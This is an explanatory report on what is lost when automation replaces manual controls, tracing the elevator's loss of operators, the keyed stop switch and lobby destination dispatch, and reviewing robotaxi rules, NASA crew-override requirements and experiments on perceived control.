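# Removing manual controls after automation: elevators, cars, aircraft and ships

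## Manual controls and what they do

When automation takes over some of the work of running a machine, designers have to decide what to do with the manual controls. A lever or pedal that nobody needs for ordinary operation still costs money, takes up room and gives people a way to make mistakes. Designers have made different choices for different machines. Passenger elevators lost their attendants but mostly kept their floor buttons. Airliners kept a stick or yoke, though on some of them software limits what the pilot can command with it. In July 2026, the Associated Press reported in *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* that US regulators had allowed Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, to charge for rides in a vehicle with no steering wheel. A proposal to allow robotaxis without brake pedals was still pending. Controls often do more than steer or start a machine,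 so removing one can take away other functions too.

### The basic terms

A manual control is a device by which a person directly commands a machine, such as a brake pedal, a lever or an elevator's floor button. NASA (2023) uses a stricter definition in its technical requirements for spacecraft that carry people, where manual control is the crew's ability to bypass automation and exert direct control. Under this definition, a crew that can only choose from options the automated guidance offers does not have manual control. An elevator's floor button hardly qualifies either, because pressing it enters a request that a computer schedules among other passengers' requests. From here on, this report uses the broader definition because it is more useful for everyday machines, but many controls that look direct only send requests of this kind.

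A manual override is a control that lets a person stop, replace or correct what the automation is doing. Cruise control, which holds a car at a set speed without the driver's foot on the gas, has two. Pressing the gas pedal takes the car above the set speed until the driver releases it, and touching the brake suspends the system until the driver presses "resume". Both pedals are ordinary manual controls, but they also count as overrides because they take precedence over the automation.

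A mode is a state of a system that determines what an input does. *Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) gives the example of a universal remote control. Someone watching a film on a video recorder gets a phone call and presses "mute", but nothing happens because the remote is still set to the recorder and "mute" is a television command. The remote has no display and its buttons do not stay down, so the user has to remember which mode it is in. An elevator's door-open button also works differently in different modes. A tap is enough in ordinary service, but in firefighters' service the button must be held down, so that a firefighter who starts to open the doors onto smoke can let go and have them close. IUEC, the elevator constructors' union, has warned its members of a fault in which the in-car stop switch makes the button respond to a tap during firefighters' service,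 which the elevator safety code does not permit.

An automation surprise occurs when an automated system does something, or fails to do something, contrary to what the person relying on it expects. Research on these surprises comes largely from airline cockpits, and *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) applies the term to flight crews and their autopilots. They also happen in cars. Degani describes setting his cruise control at 40 miles per hour in slow traffic on a rainy night. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the gas pedal, drove at 60 for about ten miles, and forgot that the system was engaged. At his exit he lifted his foot to coast down the ramp. When the car slowed to just below 40, the cruise control took over again. The car jolted forward, and he lost control as it sped into an intersection that happened to be empty.

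Andre and Degani worked through the system's states and found that its switches looked the same whether the cruise control was on but not engaged, or engaged and temporarily overridden. Even a driver who knew exactly how the system worked could not have read its state from the controls, so forgetfulness alone does not explain the incident. The incident also shows that overriding automation is different from switching it off, since pressing the gas pedal left Degani's cruise control ready to resume.

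A safe state is the condition a system should reach when something fails. For a car, this usually means being parked off the road. For a power mower, it means the blade stops when the user lets go of the handle. An airliner in flight has no safe state short of landing, which is one reason to be careful about applying lessons from elevators to aircraft. The right state can also depend on what has gone wrong. Stopping between floors is a good outcome for a runaway elevator car but a bad one in a burning building.

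The emergency stop, the control that people associate most closely with a safe state, halts a machine's hazardous motion with a single human action. For a class of lift that people operate from the landings, the Washington Administrative Code's *Control stations* requires the stop switch to be red, carry the word STOP, and cut electrical power to both the driving machine and the brake. A typical elevator brake uses electricity to stay open, so cutting the power makes it clamp shut by spring force.

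### Five jobs a control can do

A control can command the machine, stop it, let people escape, show what the machine is doing, or reassure the people who depend on it. These are working categories and don't come from a standard. They are useful because designers tend to call a control redundant once automation commands the machine, even though people may still need the control for other purposes. An ordinary elevator panel has examples of all five.

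The floor buttons command the car, in the loose sense above, and also show passengers that their calls have registered. The U.S. Access Board's *Chapter 4 Elevators and Platform Lifts*, a federal guide to the Americans with Disabilities Act accessibility standards, explains that each button must give a visual signal when a call registers and that the signal must go out when the car arrives. In a "destination-oriented" elevator, passengers enter their floor on a keypad in the lobby, and an indicator directs them to a car. Buttons inside the car are therefore no longer needed to command it, but the standards still require the car to display every floor at which it will stop and to announce each stop aloud.

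The stop switch is used only to halt a car that is doing something it should not. Automation arguably makes it more valuable for some people, since a car that answers calls by itself could start while someone is standing on its roof. LEIA's *Stop switches* (2019), a notice from the British lift industry's trade association, lists where the European standard requires the switches, all places where engineers work: in the pit, on top of the car, in the pulley room, at the lift machine, and at the inspection and test stations.

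The door-open button lets passengers reopen an elevator's doors or hold them open so they can get out. The doors open and close automatically, so a passenger who walks through in time doesn't need the button. Someone who moves slowly may need it, and so may someone who wants to leave because they are wary of a person who has just stepped in. The button will not release people from a car stuck between floors.

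The alarm or help button calls for help but does not move any part of the elevator. American elevators must have a push button marked HELP that opens two-way communication with authorized staff, and a light that comes on to acknowledge the call. To someone in a stalled elevator, the light may matter nearly as much as the rescue. *Elevator Emergency Operations*, an article in the trade magazine Elevator World, describes such features as ways to inform and reassure passengers as well as rescue them, and lists light, ventilation and communication as essential for anyone trapped.

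The same division helps with an argument about cars. In 2022 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, revised its crash-protection standards to allow for vehicles that only an automated driving system (ADS) can drive, meaning hardware and software that drive without a human driver. NHTSA's *Occupant Protection for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems* (2022) refers to "redundant manual driving controls" in such vehicles, and Open Road Law Blog's *NHTSA issues first of its kind final crashworthiness rule for automated vehicles* (2022) quoted the rule's offhand remark that the controls are "logically unnecessary". As a statement about commanding, this is nearly a tautology, because nobody needs a steering wheel if only the ADS ever steers. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, told the agency that the controls were "an absolute necessity"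 for the foreseen and unforeseen safety-critical situations that these vehicles will meet. The group was concerned with overriding the ADS, which the "logically unnecessary" remark does not address.

### Four ways of losing a control

Taking out the hardware is the plainest way to remove manual controls, and the only way that anyone can see by looking at the machine. Levin's *In A First, U.S. Clears Zoox's Steering Wheel-Free Robotaxis For Paid Rides* describes the Zoox vehicle as having no steering wheel, pedals or side mirrors.

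A control can also stay in place but come to depend on electric power or software. A hand crank raises a car window as long as its gears hold, while a window switch needs a charged battery, intact wiring and a working motor. The switch is better in normal use, and people don't notice this dependence until the fault that causes an emergency also disables the switch. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables both a system and its backup. NASA gives the example of a spacecraft whose backups are all of different types but draw their power through one conduit. If the conduit is severed, all the backups lose power despite their differences.

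In the third case, the control works but the automation can overrule it. Anti-lock braking systems, for example, release and reapply the brakes many times a second while the driver presses hard on the pedal. Similarly, some airliners have envelope protection, software that limits the pilot's commands to keep the aircraft within set bounds of speed, angle and load. The automation seldom intervenes in normal use, so a driver or pilot may first experience this in an emergency.

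A way to call for help can also replace a manual control. A passenger in a stalled elevator with no stop switch and no way to move the car can press the HELP button, and passengers in driverless taxis can get help from remote staff. The person who answers may or may not be able to move the machine, and the passenger gets no help if the line is down or nobody answers.

A single vehicle can combine several of these losses. A robotaxi might have no steering wheel, electric door latches and a button for reaching remote staff. The remedies have little in common, so it helps to identify which kind of loss affects each control. A mechanical release beside an electric latch lets passengers open the door without power, but removing the dependence on power would not help a pilot whose commands the software is limiting.

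### Operators and passengers

Whether a person should have an override depends a good deal on their role. NASA defines crew as people on board who are trained to monitor, operate and control the system, and passengers as people on board with no responsibility for any mission task. Its requirements for manual control mention crew but not passengers.

NASA requires that a spacecraft's crew be able to override high-level software and automation, including an automatic abort, whenever switching to manual control would not itself cause a catastrophe. The crew must also be able to fly the spacecraft by hand. The main exception is roughly the first 100,000 feet of the climb, where the vehicle has so little structural and thermal margin that the crew could only follow the automated guidance, and NASA concludes that they would gain nothing by taking over. The crew must also have displays, instruments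 or windows that show what the vehicle is doing, because NASA holds that nobody can fly safely by hand without them. When a launch vehicle is about to fail catastrophically, the abort must start automatically because there is no time to wait for a person. NASA also lets the crew and ground control start an abort, because they will probably have more data than the automatic system has.

The case for an operator's override depends on the operator having skill, information and enough time to use them. A passenger usually lacks the skill and the information, and may be a child, drunk or frightened, with no idea what mode the machine is in. That weakens the case for letting passengers control the machine. It weakens much less the case for letting them get out, see what is happening or contact someone. Letting them stop the machine is an intermediate case, because stopping takes no skill but can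 leave people in a worse place.

Elevator rules generally keep manual overrides but restrict access to them with keys or locked covers. ASME (2007), the elevator code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, requires a key-operated lobby switch, marked FIRE RECALL, for emergency recall of the elevators. The Florida Administrative Code's *Emergency Stop Switches and In-Car Stop Switches* permits an unlocked emergency stop switch in a fully enclosed passenger car only if the car dates from before May 14, 1979. Newer cars must have a stop switch that needs a key or sits behind a locked cover. Freight elevators and passenger cars with perforated walls must still have an emergency stop switch, presumably in the perforated cars because a hand or sleeve can go through the holes.

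People can use a locked override only if they can get the key. An elevator rescue instructor wrote in Elevator World's *A Look at A17.4* that when he visits a building before a class, the keys to the machine room, the fire service and the stop switch are often not on site.

The distinction between operator and passenger is less clear in cars. A licensed driver operates an ordinary car but is a passenger in a robotaxi. In a "dual-mode" vehicle, which either a person or an ADS can drive, the same person may be both at different times.

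### Why designers take controls away

Cost and space are two of the four reasons designers and regulators usually give for removing manual controls. NHTSA estimated that its 2022 rule would save about $995 per vehicle, and assumed that leaving out the steering controls would not in itself affect safety. Levin notes that the Zoox vehicle can drive in either direction and has two benches that face each other. A vehicle with no fixed front has no obvious place for a driver's seat.

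Another reason to remove manual controls is that people will misuse a switch within reach, deliberately or by accident. NASA requires its spacecraft to survive at least one inadvertent action, even by trained operators. The last reason is human error in general. Woods and Sarter cite analyses in which failures of human performance contributed to about 70 or 75 percent of aviation mishaps, and note that some people conclude from such figures that humans should be removed. They reject that inference and trace the accidents they studied to breakdowns in coordination between the crew and the automation.

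## Elevators: the loss of the operator, the stop switch and the floor buttons

Passenger elevators lost human control in three stages. Building owners dismissed the operators who drove them, safety codes put the passengers' stop switch behind a key, and designers of some newer buildings moved the floor buttons from the car to the lobby. *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism*, Henn's report for the American radio network NPR, treated the loss of the operator as a lesson for makers of self-driving cars. According to Henn, the automatic elevator existed by 1900 but took more than 50 years to become common because people disliked it so much. The history of the elevator trade supports only part of this account.

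### From the rope to the push button

In the 1880s, the operator of a hydraulic elevator controlled it by pulling a rope that ran over pulleys to the machine's power valve. In 1886 John H. Clark, a Boston engineer, applied for a patent on a system that replaced the rope with two electric buttons, one for up and one for down. Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators*, a series by the architectural historian Lee Gray, explains that the person in the car had to hold the button down until the car reached the right floor, because releasing it stopped the car.

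Andrew Coyle's 1891 design gave each floor its own button, and a single press sent the car there. This was easier to use, but riders could no longer stop the car by letting go. Cyprien Mailloux, an electrical engineer who patented another one-press system in 1895, put a "stop" button in the car beside "up" and "down". He wanted unskilled people to be able to run an elevator safely, particularly in private houses.

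Coyle also had to decide who controlled the car when several people wanted it at once. His design gave the rider complete control. A switch under the floor responded to a passenger's weight, and the call buttons on the landings did not work while anyone was aboard, so everyone else had to wait.

Riding one of the first automatic elevators to enter service took eight steps, according to a later part of Gray's *The History of Operatorless Elevators*. A passenger called the car, opened the shaft and car doors, got in, closed the doors, pressed a floor button, opened the doors on arrival, got out, and closed the doors again. The car answered one call at a time and could stop level with the floor only if it ran slowly. It was adequate for a house or a small apartment building, but not for an office tower during the morning rush.

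In 1925 three engineers at the elevator manufacturer Otis applied for patents on a system that could pick up several passengers along the way. They designed one version for an operator and another for passengers alone, so comparing the two panels shows which controls they thought passengers could do without. According to the same Elevator World series, the operator's panel had a safety switch that cut power to the main motor and applied the brakes. An emergency switch behind a glass cover let the car run with its doors open, in case a fire had disabled them. The operator could also skip floors when the car was full, run the car at half speed, switch to a second motor if the main one failed, and reverse the car mid-trip.

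The passengers' panel had only floor buttons, the safety switch and a direction switch. Otis had kept the safety switch, which anyone could use to stop the car, but dropped most of the controls that required someone to judge, for example, whether the car was full or whether to run it with the doors open.

These panels also contradict a detail in the NPR account. Henn calls the red stop button "the biggest calming device ever invented" and lists it among the innovations that won riders over after 1945, but Mailloux had put a stop button in his car half a century earlier, and the Otis engineers gave passengers a safety switch in 1925. Cars with operators had stop switches too. The New York Codes, Rules and Regulations' *Car emergency switch* requires one beside the controller that can cut the power and apply the brake independently of the device that drives the car. The switch was therefore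 ordinary safety equipment before anyone used it to reassure the public. Experiments could test whether such buttons do calm people.

### Why busy buildings kept their operators

Henn interviewed the historian Gray for the NPR report, but in his own articles Gray attributes most of the delay to the difficulty of handling crowds. The 1925 design partly solved this problem. With what the trade called "collective control", the car stored every call and stopped in turn for everyone going the same way. But in the version without an operator, passengers still had to open and close the doors themselves, and Gray notes that owners did not typically install it in busy buildings. He suggests that the powered doors of the time may have seemed too crude to leave unattended.

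Some owners compromised with "dual control", in which a switch set the car to manual or automatic operation. An operator drove it during the morning, noon and evening rush hours, and passengers ran it themselves when the building was quiet. This arrangement makes sense if the operator's main job was to manage crowds, but much less sense if it was to comfort nervous riders, who were more likely to be alone in the car during the quiet hours.

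The manufacturers gave the same reason. In an undated advertisement, Otis said that full-time attendants prevent overcrowding and see that people get on and off promptly. The patent *Elevator control system* describes supervision by at least one person in each car as an essential part of earlier systems. As late as 1950, Joshua Shirley, an Otis construction supervisor, argued in a patent application that cars without operators were "not practical in office buildings" with heavy traffic. He proposed moving the operator to a console on the ground floor, with a television camera and an intercom in each car. Elevator World's *1950s Innovations in Elevator Cab Design*, which describes Shirley's proposal, also describes an attempt to automate the operator's decision to pass waiting passengers when the car was full. Charles Lerch, a former Otis employee, designed a car floor made of square panels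 on springs, with a switch under each panel, so that the car would skip floors once people were standing on most of the panels.

The Empire State Building kept its elevator operators for more than 30 years after machinery had taken over the driving. When the building opened in 1931, Popular Science reported that 58 of its elevators started, stopped, leveled and worked their doors automatically. The building's engineers expected to bring about 15,000 people to the ground between 5 and 5:30 p.m. In 1963 the building still employed 100 men to run its elevators.

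Busy buildings lacked a system that could coordinate a whole group of cars. Otis installed one in an insurance company's building in Evanston, Illinois, and claimed that it made self-service practical in busy office buildings for the first time. The system favored up trips in the morning and down trips at quitting time, and Time's *Goods & Services* reported that it cost only 2½ percent more than cars with operators. The claim is a manufacturer's, but it fits the rest of the record. A better dispatching system would not have solved the problem if riders' fear had been the only obstacle.

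### The strike of 1945

On September 24, 1945, elevator operators, doormen, porters and other building workers in New York went on strike over a contract dispute. The historian Joshua Freeman, in *Working Class New York*, puts their number at 15,000. *Liftmen Strike* (1945), a dispatch from the first day in New Zealand's *Timaru Herald*, reported 11,000 strikers in 975 office buildings and described office workers climbing the stairs of the Empire State Building.

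More than 1.5 million people stayed home or milled around the streets that week, but not all of them were stranded by the lack of an elevator. About a quarter of a million garment workers, for instance, stayed out because their unions respected picket lines. Freeman gives an estimated loss to the economy of $100 million. Henn mistakenly gives the same figure as lost taxes. Federal tax collections fell by $8 million a day, or $48 million over the six days that the union's own account, 32BJ SEIU's *Our History*, gives for the strike.

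Both sides had agreed to arbitration by the fifth day, according to Timaru Herald's *Lift Workers' Strike* (1945), and the arbitrator's terms favored the strikers. Henn's report goes straight from the strike to building owners demanding automatic elevators. Owners may well have demanded them, but the number of operators suggests that the change was slower. Realtime1960s' *Elevator Man Headed for Extinction* (1963), a reposted news report, quotes the union president's estimate that New York had 35,000 operators in 1950 and 10,000 in 1963. Most of the known decline therefore came at least five years after the strike, around the time automatic systems for busy buildings went on sale.

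Owners could also save on wages by automating. An Otis representative told a convention of building managers in 1927 that running two elevators around the clock took four operators and cost about $4,000 a year. The Empire State Building's managers expected to recover the $2 million cost of 58 automatic elevators within five years by dismissing 65 operators. The strike may have made owners keener to automate, but the savings on wages alone could have paid for the change. The occupation has since all but vanished. Quartz's *Over the last 60 years automation has totally eliminated just one US occupation* reports the economist James Bessen's finding that automation eliminated only one of 270 detailed occupations in the 1950 census, elevator operator.

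### How much riders feared automatic cars

Some riders were uneasy, but the evidence is limited and comes mostly from the 1950s and 1960s. On NPR, Gray described people who walked into an automatic elevator, saw no operator and walked straight back out. Gray did not say when or where this happened, or how many people did it.

The best evidence from the period is a 1954 *New Yorker* article, which Elevator World's *Talking Elevators* quotes at length. The magazine reported that the public "remains leery of" self-service elevators, and that owners kept operators in new automatic cars until they thought their tenants were brave enough to press the buttons. If so, some owners were paying operators they no longer needed to run the elevators, purely because of how tenants felt. But the article was a humorous piece by a journalist who had gone for a ride, and was not based on a survey. It also describes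 a delay that began after manufacturers could already sell cars that ran without operators in busy buildings, so it cannot explain why operators remained in earlier decades.

Other people were afraid of who else might be in the car. In 1953 the president of a Chicago local with 4,000 operators and starters campaigned against automatic elevators by telling tenants that operators prevented assaults, robberies and even murders. Pessimists Archive's *Chicago Union Opens Drive Against Automatic Elevators* (1953) reproduces the newspaper report, which also mentions the union's fear for its members' jobs. The New York report of 1963 describes young women who refused to board an empty car and waited until half a dozen people were in it, but adds that no police figures showed a rise in crime since automatic elevators had become popular. Operators had served as witnesses and chaperones as well as drivers,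 and some buildings replaced that part of the job with a television camera and a doorman watching the screen.

Automatic elevators also confused passengers. When manufacturers introduced recorded announcements, the trade press described them as a help to people who were used to an attendant. Westinghouse introduced its "Phantom Voice" in 1954 in one of the ten automatic elevators at the National Distillers Building in New York. A recorded voice asked passengers to press a floor button if nobody had, and to let go of the door if someone was holding it. When the *New Yorker*'s reporter pressed the red emergency button, the car stopped and the voice explained why, then told him to pull the button out if the emergency was over. After a mechanical failure, it announced that a protective device had stopped the car and asked passengers to ring the alarm bell. In another version, passengers could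 talk to an engineer through the speaker.

Otis followed in 1955 with "Elevoice", which played short messages from a rotating magnetic drum and could also announce the day's sale items in a department store. The recordings took over one of the operator's duties, telling people what was happening. Neither company seems to have published any measurement of whether the recordings calmed riders.

Traffic explains most of the delay in removing operators before about 1950 better than reluctance does. After that, reluctance probably kept operators in some buildings for a few more years, but a magazine's impression and a union's campaign are not enough evidence to determine how many years.

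### The stop switch goes behind a key

Once elevators ran without operators, any passenger could use the stop switch, which had been in the charge of one trained person. In *Elevator Syndrome*, a humorous column in the newsletter of Duke University's medical center, McClees (1967) asked readers whether they had ever thrown the stop switch to hold the doors open while they finished gossiping, and mentioned people who flipped the emergency switch so that the car would not stop before it reached their floor. McClees evidently expected colleagues to recognize themselves, but a humorous column cannot show how common the habit was.

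The clearest date for the stop switch's removal is May 14, 1979, Florida's cutoff for unlocked stop switches in enclosed passenger cars. An earlier text of the Florida Administrative Code, adopted in 1990 and amended in 1994, already required the lock and cited a rule in A17.1, the American elevator code, as its basis. The cutoff date suggests that the national code changed in the late 1970s, though states adopt new editions at different times. Florida's current code also lets owners of older elevators remove the unlocked switch if the state approves in writing, so the regulator probably did not think passengers needed it. European practice is similar, since the stop switches on the British trade association's list are all for engineers.

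Florida's rule contains no explanation of the change, so any account of the reasons is partly inference. Casual misuse of the kind McClees described wastes other people's time, but stopping a car between floors is more serious because it strands the people inside. A stop switch that anyone can reach also lets an attacker trap a victim between floors. That would have been an obvious worry given the fears about crime in unattended cars, but there is no attack of this kind in the reports from Chicago and New York. The risk of stranding is enough to justify a lock, because a passenger who stopped a car could not drive it to a landing as an operator could, and could only release the switch and hope that the car would carry on.

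Several devices now do parts of the stop switch's old job. Passengers can press the door-open button if there is danger at the doors, and the doors reopen when they meet an obstruction. Protective devices stop the car automatically if there is a mechanical fault, as passengers heard in the Phantom Voice recording in 1954. Someone who needs help can press the alarm or talk to a person outside. None of these lets a passenger halt a moving car for a reason that the designers did not foresee. In most such cases, a passenger is better off pressing the button for the next floor, since the car will then stop at a landing and open its doors, but this is possible only in a car with floor buttons.

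### The floor buttons move to the lobby

In a conventional elevator, passengers choose only "up" or "down" before boarding and select a floor once inside. With destination dispatch, they enter the floor before boarding. Leo Port, an Australian engineer, patented the idea in 1961, but the relay circuits of the day could not do the necessary calculations economically. Woodman and Musalekar, in *Is Destination Dispatch User Friendly?*, credit the manufacturer Schindler with the first commercial version, which came after affordable microprocessors arrived in the 1980s.

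A rider enters a floor number on a keypad or touchscreen in the lobby. The computer assigns a car, and the screen shows the letter that marks its door. In a full system, the car has no floor buttons because riders have already entered their floors, but it still has the emergency communication device and a set of buttons for firefighters. Partial systems use the keypad only on the main floor and leave a normal panel in the car.

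Sending people with the same destination to the same car saves time by reducing the number of stops. Suppose that 20 people are going to ten floors, two to each floor, and fill two cars. If they board at random, ten to a car, each car will stop at between seven and eight floors on average. If the computer puts each pair in the same car, each car will stop at only five. Manufacturers claim savings of up to 30 percent in waiting and travel time, according to FacilitiesNet's *Eliminating In-Cab Elevator Controls*. But Woodman and Musalekar note that riders may wait longer in the lobby for their assigned car, and may not notice any improvement outside peak hours.

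The system works well as long as riders go where it sends them and do not change their minds. UCSF, a university medical campus in San Francisco, tells staff in *Destination Dispatch Elevators* that anyone who boards the wrong car or arrives at the wrong floor must get out and start again at a keypad, using an access card. A car with no assignment will not move and shows no floor number, so a rider who steps into one must press the door-open button to get out. A rider who changes their mind in a moving car must wait until it stops at a floor somebody else has chosen or at their own original destination. Riders who feel unwell, or uneasy about a fellow passenger, lose the option they had in a conventional car of getting off at the next floor.

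The computer also has less information than an operator would. It counts requests, not people, so if one member of a group enters the floor for everybody, it may send too many passengers to one car. If someone enters a floor and then doesn't board, the car still stops there.

Destination dispatch can carry riders in the wrong direction at first. Conventional elevators avoid this by lighting an arrow when they arrive, so that people going down don't board a car going up. In a destination system, the computer assigns a car as soon as the rider enters a floor, and the rider boards that car whichever way it is heading. Gerstenmeyer and Peters, in *Reverse Journeys and Destination Control*, show that at busy times the computer may have to either take the rider the wrong way first or refuse the request with a message such as "no lift available, please try again later".

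Researchers simulated a working day in an office building with six elevators serving 14 floors above two entrance levels. Allowing elevators to carry riders away from their destination before taking them there cut the average wait during the worst five minutes by more than 10 seconds. The researchers recommend displaying the order of the stops so that riders don't mistake a detour for a fault. They argue that this would reduce anxiety, citing a general essay about the psychology of waiting in line. Their simulation measured waiting and travel times, but not how riders felt about the detours. People do sometimes deliberately board a conventional elevator going the wrong way because they expect to arrive sooner, but a detour is presumably easier to accept when the rider has chosen it.

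The evidence on usability is weak, and much of it comes from people with something to sell. Woodman and Musalekar find the systems unfriendly and unintuitive, especially in buildings open to the public, but they work for a supplier that makes a touchscreen meant to solve the problem. Elevator company representatives told FacilitiesNet that the systems are simple after one use but can stymie first-time visitors. These are trade opinions rather than controlled tests with riders, and they describe confusion and frustration but do not mention panic. Some consultants recommend the systems mainly for offices and apartment buildings, where most people will have used them before.

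Accessibility rules address some of the difficulties for riders with disabilities. In a conventional lobby, a blind rider can follow the sound of the first car to arrive, but with destination dispatch the rider has to find one particular door. Corada's *Guide to the ADA Standards* explains that each car in the group must have visible and audible signals that distinguish it from the others, and that raised characters and braille on both sides of the doorway must identify the car as well as the floor. Many keypads also have a key with a wheelchair symbol, which can trigger spoken instructions and allow more time to board, depending on the system. We cannot judge from the rules alone how well a blind person, or one who walks slowly, manages in a crowded lobby.

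### Stalled cars, power cuts and fires

Passengers in a stalled elevator have very little control and are usually advised not to try to take more. The University of Toronto's *What to do if you think you're trapped in an elevator* warns people not to force the doors. It suggests pressing the door-open button first, then the button for the main floor, then the one for the current floor, because a car that seems stuck may only be blocked from going to a restricted floor. If that fails, the help button connects the caller to a live dispatcher, who sends a mechanic within 45 minutes. A rider in a destination-dispatch car without floor buttons could try only the door-open and help buttons.

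In nearly one in three of the university's entrapment calls, the mechanic arrives to find the elevator running normally and nobody inside. Some callers presumably got out by themselves, since the university asks people to call back if they do. These calls waste a mechanic's time, but pressing the help button needlessly does not strand anyone, as pulling a stop switch needlessly does.

A power failure can stop every car in a building at once. The brakes hold each car in place, which protects passengers from a fall but leaves some of them between floors. Getting them out is a job for trained people. ASME's *Guide for emergency personnel*, written for firefighters and trained building staff, covers standby power, which lets a building run elevators when the normal supply is down, and rescue from stalled cars. An instructor explains in Elevator World that the guide reserves some rescue procedures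 for rescue and fire department personnel.

Manual control comes back most fully during a fire. Firefighters' service has two phases. In Phase I, the cars stop answering ordinary calls and return to a designated floor, where passengers can get out and firefighters can find the cars. A firefighter can start Phase I with a key in the lobby. In Phase II, a firefighter boards a car, switches it to fire operation with a key, and chooses the floor and works the doors by hand. The car no longer responds to calls from the landings, so the firefighter has sole use of it, much as Coyle's riders did in 1891. Even destination-dispatch cars keep floor buttons for this purpose.

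New York City's *Emergency operation and signaling devices* also bars any device that measures the load in a car from preventing either phase of emergency operation. An overload sensor normally protects passengers by keeping a crowded car at the landing, but in a fire it could hold back a crew with heavy equipment or stop a full car from leaving a dangerous floor.

Some buildings add an automatic service that uses the elevators to evacuate occupants. New York City's rules require this service to work before firefighters' operation begins, and provide key switches for recalling a whole bank of elevators or a single car. The automation can thus move many people early in an emergency, and trained people can take over when they arrive.

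This arrangement depends on equipment that a building may go years without using. The rescue instructor who often found keys missing also found that many buildings lacked the required logs for checking that Phase I and Phase II worked.

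## Why people want a control they may never use

People may value a control they never touch because it lets them believe they could change or end a situation. Psychologists call this belief perceived control, whether or not it is true. If the belief is calming, an elevator's red stop button might have reassured riders who never pressed it, as Henn supposed in an account for NPR. Since about 1970, psychologists have tested the idea with loud noise, electric shocks, caffeine and air enriched with carbon dioxide. People who thought they had control usually felt less distress or performed better afterwards. However, the results for panic attacks conflict, and none of the experiments tested people in a stalled vehicle.

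### The unused button and the fake antidote

The best-known experiments are by David Glass and Jerome Singer, American psychologists who studied the effects of city noise. They played bursts of loud noise at unpredictable moments while people worked on simple tasks. They gave some participants a button that they said would end the noise, but asked them not to press it unless they had to. As long as nobody pressed it, participants with and without the button heard the same noise. After the noise ended, those who had the button persisted longer with insoluble puzzles and missed fewer errors when proofreading.

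The timing of this difference matters. Glass and Singer's paper on the after-effects of noise appears in the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Proceedings of the International Congress on Noise as a Public Health Problem* (1973). The volume's editor, hearing researcher W. Dixon Ward, distinguished effects that occur during noise from those that follow it, and remarked that the apparent harm to people's work tends to "vanish into thin air" when researchers look for it in the laboratory. Glass and Singer found it by testing people after the noise had stopped. Someone who sits calmly through a breakdown might likewise be worse off later.

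The noise studies show little about the body's response to stress. Glass, Singer and Pennebaker note in *Behavioral and Physiological Effects of Uncontrollable Environmental Events* that the after-effects are mainly poorer performance soon after the noise. *Controllable and uncontrollable stress in humans* reports an experiment that measured a physical response. Ten healthy volunteers were exposed to 100-decibel noise on two days, once with control over it and once without. Without control, they reported more helplessness, tension and anxiety, and their blood contained more of a hormone that helps drive the stress response. Comparing each person's responses on the two days removes many of the differences between individuals, but ten is a very small sample.

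People can have control over the start of something unpleasant as well as its end. Sherrod, Hage and colleagues (1977) compared control over starting a noise, control over ending it, and control over both in *Effects of personal causation and perceived control*. Their subtitle states the conclusion, "the more control, the better". Passengers who choose to board an elevator already have some control over the start of the trip, so a stop button would add control over its end.

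Telch, Silverman and Schmidt (1996), in *Effects of Anxiety Sensitivity and Perceived Control on Emotional Responding*, came close to testing the elevator button's supposed effect, using caffeine. They screened 7,064 students and recruited 72 with no history of panic disorder. About half had an unusually strong fear of bodily signs of anxiety, such as a racing heart, and the rest had unusually little. Each student drank 450 milligrams of caffeine, roughly the amount in four cups of coffee. The experimenters gave half of the students a supposed antidote and told them to try their hardest not to take it. They told the other students that the effects would probably last several hours.

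Nobody took the antidote, but after 75 minutes the fearful students who had it beside them averaged 3.6 on a scale of panic-related symptoms, compared with 9.1 for fearful students without it. Among less fearful students, the averages were almost identical, at 1.6 and 1.7. This suggests that an unused control mainly helps people who are already prone to anxiety, although the difference in its effect between fearful and less fearful students was not statistically significant.

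The experiment has two other weaknesses. The students without the antidote heard that they faced hours of symptoms, and that warning alone could have made them more anxious. Also, only three students had panic attacks, two with the antidote and one without, which is too few to show whether the antidote made attacks more or less likely.

### The dial and the carbon dioxide

Breathing extra carbon dioxide can set off panic attacks in people with panic disorder. In 1989 Sanderson, Rapee and Barlow had 20 such patients breathe air containing 5.5 percent carbon dioxide for 15 minutes. Each patient had a dial attached to the chair and was told that turning it would reduce the gas whenever a light was on. The light stayed on throughout for ten patients and never came on for the other ten. The dial did nothing, so all 20 breathed the full mixture.

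The patients who believed they had no control reported more and stronger symptoms and more catastrophic thoughts, and were significantly more likely to report a panic attack. The illusion of control alone seems to have made the difference. But each group had only ten people, all with a diagnosed disorder, and the main measures were self-reports.

Ten years later, a larger experiment found no such effect on panic. *Instructional Set and Physiological Response to CO2 Inhalation* reports a test of 37 patients with panic disorder and 16 healthy people. Some received standard information, others received repeated assurances of safety, and the rest learned to use a dial that actually reduced the carbon dioxide. The patients' rate of panic attacks did not differ significantly between the three groups, and none of the healthy participants had a panic attack at either of the two concentrations tested.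 Reassurance made people feel less breathless, at least at the lower concentration.

The later study had better safeguards against experimenters influencing the outcome. It delivered the instructions by videotape, and the raters who judged whether a patient had panicked did not know which tape the patient had watched. But it split 37 patients into three groups of only about a dozen each. The researchers calculated that the study had a 53 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size they expected, or 67 percent under a more lenient test. Because it could easily have missed a real effect of that size, it casts doubt on the 1989 result but does not refute it.

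*Disorder Relevant or Disorder Specific* (2025), a study of the fear of losing control, still cites the earlier experiment as evidence that an illusion of control eases panic symptoms. It is better to treat that claim as unsettled until someone repeats the experiment with many more patients.

### Whether real control matters

The dial and antidote experiments separate believing in control from having it. Other experiments have given people real control and asked how much they felt they had. In *A Translational Paradigm to Study the Effects of Uncontrollable Stress in Humans* (2020), nearly 100 people endured an unpleasant stimulus. One group could end it by working out the right response, which they managed about 60 percent of the time, while the other had no way to end it. The first group felt more in control, but both groups rated the stimulus as equally unpleasant. Similarly, a working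 stop button might help passengers feel less powerless during an alarming ride without reducing their alarm.

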